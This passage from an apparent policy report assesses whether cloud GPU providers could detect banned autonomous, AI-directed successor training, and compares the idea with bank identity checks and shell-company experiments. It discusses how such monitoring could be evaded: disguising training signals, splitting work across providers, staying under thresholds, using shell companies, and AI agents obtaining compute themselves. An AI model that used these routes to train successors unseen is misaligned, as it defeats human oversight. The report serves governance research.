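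| Signal | Do providers collect it? | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most operations the customer could have performed |
| Traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are working on one job |
| Data entering and leaving the cluster | Yes, and some bill for it | Whether machines elsewhere are taking part |
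| Power use | Yes, for maintenance | How busy the machines are |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Whether the work resembles training |

Billing data are the hardest for a customer to falsify, because the provider generates them. Network traffic is most informative for large jobs, where hundreds of machines exchange results in a regular pattern. A loop that fits on one eight-GPU server produces no traffic between machines, so the provider loses one of its better clues.

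### Recognising training

When a finished model answers a question, data only pass forward through it. Training adds a backward pass to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change, then a step that updates them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. These extra steps change how a chip uses power and memory, so a provider can look for training without knowing what the model is learning.

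*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification of this kind as an unsolved problem. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that was 95% accurate in telling apart AI jobs built on ten different model designs. They warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial cloud. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

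Results had improved by June 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings, one second apart, from sensors built into the GPU, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised training they tried, when the classifier had not been trained on that kind of disguise.

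Software reads these sensors, so a regulator has to trust whoever runs the machines. A cloud customer normally can't alter the readings, but the provider can. That would be a problem in case B if the Malaysian provider wanted to keep its customer.

An inspector could instead attach a separate instrument. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. But someone would have to install a probe on every GPU and protect it from tampering, which would be demanding for a data centre with thousands of small customers.

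A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and built a method to track it as its rhythm drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, an innocent data centre checked every five minutes would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a day, which cut false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

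Their method is poorly suited to small loops. The simulated innocent data centre contains four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of an existing model), which the detector has to treat as background. A single GPU also doesn't pause to exchange results with others, and on one Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the card's power use by only about 0.4%. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could set it off. Nobody has yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre.

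Classification may also become harder as methods change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may become too similar to tell apart by their signals. Reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, already makes the two more alike, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as a finished model does.

### Measuring the size of the work

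Providers can estimate how much computing a customer does much more easily than they can tell what it is for. Heim and colleagues call this estimate "compute accounting", and the simple version uses the same arithmetic that gave the totals for the three loops. Eight H100s can perform at most about 4.8 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations in a week, so a provider can rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations on them in that time without looking at the work.

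The estimate is an upper limit on a customer's total computing, not the amount used for any one model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total computing may be two to four times what the final training run used, because of earlier attempts. In a training loop the ratio could be far higher, since most experiments fail. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded branches of development would let developers game the rules. Counting everything a customer runs includes those branches, and the provider doesn't have to work out which experiments led to which model. But a customer that trains many unrelated models will look more significant than it is.

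The size of a training run can also be a poor guide to what it achieved, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a later model that received extra training in reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably used less than 10% as much computing as GPT-4o's pretraining, yet o1 did substantially better on hard science and mathematics questions. Spending the same computing on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A provider could measure such a run accurately and still see little reason to report it.

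### Whether an AI system directs the training

No published study appears to have tested whether a provider can recognise AI-directed training from its own signals. Rahman and Tajdari treat "is this GPU training?" as the fundamental question. Neither their classifier nor the two that use power measurements try to identify who started a run.

The timing of launches is weak evidence, since ordinary scheduling software also runs through the night. A provider that reported customers based on timing would not know how often it was wrong until someone collected labelled examples of both scheduling software and AI agents at work.

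Network traffic might help a little. An agent hosted by an AI company exchanges messages with that company's servers, so a compute provider might notice a training machine contacting them between runs. But a researcher using a coding assistant generates similar traffic. The AI company sees much more, including the agent's instructions, the code it writes and its reasons for keeping or dropping a change. Enforcers of a ban on autonomous successor training might therefore get better evidence from the companies that supply agents than from those that rent out GPUs, though not when a team runs the agent on its own machines.

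Customers could also use a protected area in some modern chips to prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest of it. In principle, the chip could block a training run unless an authorised person had signed an approval. The signature would show that someone had used the right key, but not that they had read the proposal. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that such techniques were not yet proven in commercial use.

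Identity checks will matter more if AI agents become able to obtain their own computing power, because an account might then have no responsible person behind it.

### How many innocent customers a provider would flag

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 3,000 train models and ten of those run a banned loop. The provider applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once to each customer, and the classifier errs at the rates they measured.

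| Customers | Number | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Running a banned loop | 10 | about 10 |
| Training lawfully | 2,990 | about 2,957 |
| Not training | 7,000 | about 214 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 3,181 |

The provider catches almost all the banned loops but also flags about 3,171 innocent customers, or more than 300 for each guilty one. Only 214 of them are flagged because the classifier makes a mistake. The rest really are training AI, which is legal when it isn't autonomous, so a perfect classifier would still flag 2,990 innocent customers. Better sensors can't solve this problem, because they detect whether a customer is training, not whether the training is autonomous.

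The provider could narrow the list by investigating only customers with very large orders, but it would then miss the small loops. A second test could also narrow the list, though nobody has built one. If it recognised every AI-directed loop and wrongly flagged only 5% of other customers, it would leave about 160 innocent customers alongside the ten guilty ones, few enough for a small team to investigate.

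The numbers would be better under a rule that forbade some customers to train at all. If a customer had declared that it would only run a finished model, a flag would contradict that declaration, and the provider would have reason to ask about it. Renters A and B do not need to lie, because they can truthfully say that they are training models.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. They expect regulators to prefer a lower threshold, which misses less but raises more false alarms, and providers to prefer a higher one. If a law let providers set the threshold, the classifier would probably miss more.

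### Work divided between providers

A provider sees only the work on its own machines. If a project is split equally among three providers, each bills for a third of it and has no ordinary way of learning about the rest. Even a single provider may miss a large project run in short bursts, because each burst may look like a separate small job. To count all the bursts together, the provider would have to keep a running total over many months and link accounts with the same owner. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for recognising a single customer behind several accounts.

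Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that providers could detect most training that customers divide up if the providers pooled their records. They use "structuring" to cover both dividing work and disguising it. Providers would report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using a code in place of each customer's name. The goal is to delay evasion rather than make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, and they count an evasion method as effectively safe if it forces the developer to take three years or more, since other developers will have moved ahead by then.

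The proposal assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them check identities, and that they share information on large jobs. The first assumption is reasonable for a run of 10²⁶ operations but fails for a small loop, which hundreds of providers could host. The third depends on what counts as large. Performing 10²⁵ operations in 18 months takes about 530 H100s in constant use. If ten providers each hosted a tenth of the work, each would see an unremarkable order of about 53 GPUs. To catch that project, providers would have to share information on customers of that size, and they would still miss the eight-GPU loop.

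Pooling helps less with small loops, because a team that needs only eight GPUs has no reason to divide its work among providers. The provider already sees the whole project but has no reason to think it matters.

For larger projects, a pool would be useful only if providers identified customers by their beneficial owners, so that two subsidiaries of one company appeared together. Providers would also have to convert different chips' hours into the same unit and keep the records for at least as long as a training project might last. Someone would have to run the pool, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests a government programme for sharing information between providers.

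American competition law could be an obstacle because it restricts what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim point to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise concerns. They recommend similar guidance for computing power. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

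An American pool would not include renter B's provider in Malaysia or Singapore unless that provider agreed to join or its government required it to. Heim and colleagues suggest easing privacy disputes with allies by having US providers report a foreign customer to the government of the country where the customer is based. An American provider would then report renter D to a European government, which has a reason to care about the ban D is breaking. If Malaysia adopted the same practice, B's provider would report B to the United States. Someone would still need to decide which customers to report.

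### How far developers have spread training

The scheme would face a more basic challenge if developers no longer needed large clusters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training that one organisation spreads over several of its clusters from training on machines contributed by a community. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down, and increase the risk of structuring. They add that export controls would remain relevant because the training would still need chips.

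In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s at a time on three continents for about 42 days. The machines exchanged results far less often than in normal training, so ordinary internet connections were enough. The model was trained on one trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 6 × 10²² operations, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token. At $2.50 to $3 an hour each, renting 112 H100s for 42 days would cost at most about $340,000.

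INTELLECT-2 followed in May 2025. Prime Intellect improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using machines contributed by volunteers around the world. This kind of training is easier to spread out because many machines can generate answers independently while a smaller group updates the model.

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was a much larger project. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, still only about 5% of 10²⁵. H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would need about 330,000 GPU-hours, costing $0.8 million to $1 million. Training over the internet is usually less efficient, so the real cost was probably higher.

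These projects show that developers can distribute serious training runs across sites, but not yet that they can train a frontier model this way. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on 512 GPUs in a single cluster, which suggests that developers still prefer one site when they can get it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), however, argues that recent methods could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware and that regulations should be designed to detect it.

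Transformer's article argues instead that the separate sites would remain visible, because each would still be large and linking them would take a lot of fibre-optic cable. That is a good argument about frontier training, but it does not apply to a project like INTELLECT-1, which used 14 ordinary eight-GPU servers at its peak. Cloud identity checks would also miss any machines that participants owned rather than rented.

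### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers pay partly for confidentiality. An AI company's code, data and training methods may be its most valuable property, and several large providers sell AI models of their own. A start-up renting from Google or Microsoft might reasonably worry that monitoring would give a competitor a detailed record of its experiments.

Supporters reply that the scheme needs only metadata. Egan and Heim would rely on chip-hours and machine types, which the provider already has. Rahman and Tajdari's sensor readings contain no code, training data or model weights. Heim and colleagues add that providers could keep the detailed records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

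But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical measurements to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even to reconstruct users' text. A probe that an inspector installs to detect training might therefore expose the same information. Inspectors could respond by recording less. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second, but they did not test how much private information the reduced recordings still contained.

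The chips themselves could also run checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that would confirm specific facts about a job without giving anyone the customer's code or data. These methods are attractive for narrow questions, such as whether a run exceeded a set number of operations. But they need a precise definition of what to confirm, and "little or no human decision" is not yet precise enough.

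Customers abroad have another reason for distrust. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Europe's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. If an American provider began reporting on European researchers, some would probably move to a provider with no such duty, even if they had broken no law. Limiting reports to very large customers would ease that objection but would leave small training loops unmonitored.

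## What identity checks have achieved in banking and company formation

Few cloud providers have been legally required to verify their customers' identities, so nobody can yet measure how well such checks work on people who rent GPUs. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, and the 2024 US proposal for cloud providers copied much of their procedure. Researchers have tested banks, and the firms that set up companies, by posing as prospective customers and writing to thousands of them.

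### How US bank checks work

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws make American banks keep records on their customers and report some transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Each bank must run a compliance program with four parts: internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Proposes New Rule*, 2026).

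When a person opens an account, the bank obtains their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verifies enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Since 2018 it has also had to identify a company's beneficial owners. The company supplies these names, and the bank can normally accept them unless it has reason to doubt them. The bank confirms that each person exists, but usually not that they own the company.

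A bank must file a cash report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, and it must add together smaller transactions that it knows are for the same person. American institutions filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. They also filed about 4.6 million reports on activity that looked suspicious, which can involve smaller sums.

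Customers can avoid a published threshold by staying below it, so in 1986 Congress made structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid the report, a separate crime. It carries up to five years in prison, even if the money was honestly earned. Prosecutors have to prove intent to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

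In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 278 cases in which the tax authorities had seized money over suspected structuring, and found that the money was from a legal source in about nine out of ten. A shop that deposits $9,000 every Friday can appear to be structuring, and so could a research group that launches forty short training runs a day. A similar offence for computing power would also need proof of purpose.

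### Thousands of invented customers

Criminals can get around a bank's checks by opening accounts through a shell company, which has no real business but can own property and hold money. Most shell companies are legal. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects governments to be able to find out who owns shell companies. In practice, their ability to do so usually depends on whether the firm that forms the company asks its customer for identification.

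In *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report that became a book in 2014, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether company formation firms ask customers for identity documents. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 consultants who wanted to form a company. Each consultant mentioned tax, liability and confidentiality, and nearly all asked what documents the firm would need.

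The researchers assigned 12 versions of the email at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect differences in the customers. The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Denmark and New Zealand. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third group had links to countries associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the FATF rule or the penalties for breaking it, and in one version the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

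In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo document. In 22%, they asked for no identification at all. The table gives results for the international sample, which excluded most US firms.

| Customer | Emails | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
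| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Mentioned the FATF rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Offered to pay extra | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

Riskier customers got fewer replies, but the firms that replied did not check them more closely. About 64% of replies to the low-risk consultants asked for some identification, compared with 63% for both the corruption and terrorism profiles. Reminding firms of the rule made no significant difference. Offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

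More than 90% of the firms that ignored the researchers' emails also ignored a harmless follow-up, so most of the silence was not a sign of caution. Some of it probably was, because the researchers assigned the emails at random and firms ignored the terrorism profile 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk one.

Most surprisingly, anonymous companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. To get one, a customer would have had to approach an average of 7.8 firms in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. In the separate US sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents, and 41.5% of those that replied asked for no identity documents.

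None of the firms approached in the United Arab Emirates offered an anonymous company. Malaysia ranked just behind the countries with perfect records, and Singapore ranked near the middle. Some national results are based on as few as 25 emails, so small differences in rank mean little. But an American team that formed a company in one of these places might have faced a stricter check than at home. Because poorer countries did better, Findley and colleagues infer that enforcing the rule need not be expensive.

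The researchers did not buy any companies, so a firm that asked for no identification by email might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale, although it had every opportunity to mention this in its replies.

### A repeat ten years later, and a test of banks

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails that produced an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real, but the results show no sign of improvement.

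Findley and colleagues also compared firms' behaviour in the first round with the strictness of each country's written rules. They call the relationship relatively strong, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries.

A related experiment tested banks, which regulators supervise much more closely. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how researchers set up 12 real companies and trusts in places with different reputations, then emailed about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms asking them to open accounts for these entities. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an early draft, reports that banks answered 22.7% of the emails, and that 116 scholars surveyed had expected banks to respond strongly to risk.

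Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in their summary of the article *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which counts against the idea that banks were knowingly taking risks for profit. The researchers think that staff follow a standard procedure for everyone. When banks did react to the riskiest customers, they tended to refuse them instead of checking them more carefully.

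About a third of the replies that requested identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough. In 2009, Thai authorities found North Korean weapons on a plane that a New Zealand shell company had leased. A court convicted the company's registered director, Lu Zhang, of 74 counts of giving a false address, but released her when it became clear that she knew of no other crimes (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014). A GPU provider that checks only the person who signs the contract could likewise have genuine documents on file without knowing who is behind the customer.

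### Weaker ownership rules in the United States

Public registers of company owners were meant to fix this, but many rely on unverified information from companies. Findley and colleagues found an entry in the British register for a "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was listed as "Heaven".

The United States created its own non-public register of company owners, then exempted most of the companies it was meant to cover. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many American companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted them in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). It will also delete the data US persons have already reported. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports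 that several states have sued and asked a court to stop the deletion. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

This change affects investigators more directly than cloud providers, which never had access to the federal register. Renter B, the American team using a Malaysian or Singaporean provider, might rent through a new American company. If investigators found that company's name in the provider's records, they could no longer look up its owners in the register and would need other evidence, such as bank records.

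Banks still have to identify the owners of their corporate customers, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains, but they now do so less often. Until February 2026, they had to repeat the check each time a company opened another account. Under the order described in Troutman Pepper Locke's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Requirements Under CDD Rule* (2026), they now check once per customer, and again only if the risk or new information warrants it.

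On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed making that relief permanent. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks can ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it, and stop them from accepting a taxpayer number in place of an owner's Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026) reports FinCEN's estimate that the 14,554 covered institutions open about 5.46 million company accounts a year.

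A company can change owners between opening one account and the next, so a repeated identity check can turn up new information. Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental company, had two new owners in 2023, and a provider that had checked it only in January would have had the wrong owner on record by spring. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly, which is fair when nothing has changed.

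US regulators still favor customer identity checks, and in June 2026 they proposed requiring them of companies that issue stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value (FinCEN, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

### How much money the system stops, and at what cost

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder. The most quoted estimate, 2% to 5% of the world's economic output, comes from the International Monetary Fund in 1998, according to Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?*. More recent totals vary widely. The Free Press Journal's *$4.4 Trillion Could Buy Everyone a Laptop* gives $4.4 trillion for 2025, while Gulf News' *$5.5 trillion lost to money laundering every year worldwide, new research shows* reports an estimate of $5.5 trillion a year from Napier AI, which sells software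 to detect money laundering.

Law enforcement agencies seize or freeze less than 1% of criminal proceeds, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime*. That percentage depends on an uncertain estimate of total proceeds, but it would still be below 2% if the total were half as large. INTERPOL's *Critical measures needed to fight money laundering and terrorist financing* reports that almost 80% of countries are rated low or moderate for how effectively they recover criminal assets.

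Compliance costs are also uncertain. The policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that they were more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered worldwide. The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks that year and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. If cloud checks followed that pattern, small GPU providers would spend a larger share of their operating expenses on compliance than Amazon or Microsoft.

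Seizures are an incomplete measure of success because they leave out crimes that people abandoned because they could not move the money safely, and investigations in which a bank's records helped convict someone without recovering much. Nobody has a good estimate of either. But David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a matter of ticking boxes.

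### What carries over to GPU rental

Requiring firms to identify their customers does little unless someone checks whether the firms comply. In the shell-company experiment, company-formation firms in several countries that regulate them almost always asked for identification. An identity-check rule for cloud providers would probably need similar supervision, especially of small providers with no compliance department.

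The experiments also suggest that regulators should not rely on providers to judge which customers are risky. Banks have trained staff and detailed lists of warning signs, and most still treated everyone alike. A GPU provider told to look out for "suspicious AI research" would have much less guidance. It might ask every customer to fill in the same form, or turn away unfamiliar research groups to be safe.

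Banks also have the advantage of being able to check customers against sanctions lists. FinCEN can send them the names of people suspected of terrorism or significant money laundering, and they must then search their records, normally within two weeks, and report any match. Banks that register with FinCEN are also legally protected when they share suspicions with one another.

No such list of barred researchers exists. A ban on autonomous successor training would apply to everyone, so a list could contain only people the authorities already suspected or had caught. Cloud providers could still copy the search procedure, which would let investigators who had the names of renter A's team ask every American provider about them at once. That would work only if providers kept identity records on Americans, which the 2024 proposal did not require, and the search would not reach B's provider.

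In other ways, cloud providers are in a stronger position than banks. A few companies dominate the cloud market, while the United States had 4,336 banks at the end of 2025, according to Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?*. Cloud providers also have records of how their machines are used. When a bank notices a suspicious transfer, the money may already be gone. A cloud provider can stop a training run within minutes, although it cannot recover a model that the customer has already downloaded.

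Banks have better evidence than GPU providers do of what a transaction is for. They can follow money from one account to another, and the bank at the other end has its own records. Fraud and theft also have victims, who may complain. A training loop can run from start to finish on one server, with no victim and no second company involved.

These differences matter most for small, repeated rentals. A bank can add up a customer's cash each day and compare the total with a low threshold, while small training loops fall far below the AI thresholds. A structuring offence, which bans splitting activity to stay under a threshold, would not help much because these loops are small enough without being split. Governments could lower the AI thresholds, but financial regulators recently decided against a similar step. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a 2020 plan to cut the threshold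 for keeping records on cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Eyes Ban on Transactions with Shady Mexican Casinos*.

If a team keeps renting through the same account, the provider can build a history and notice when the owners or the pattern of use change, which it could not do from a single transaction. A one-time identity check, like the one banks now make, would miss a change of owner. If the team moves to another provider, the new provider starts without that history.

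Regulators could also use Findley and colleagues' method and send test customers to GPU providers. The researchers estimated that a firm needed only three to five minutes to answer each of their emails, so the tests would take up little of the providers' time. They could show whether a provider asks for the real owner's passport or asks what the computing power is for, but not whether it would notice if an honest customer with genuine documents later let an AI system take over the training.
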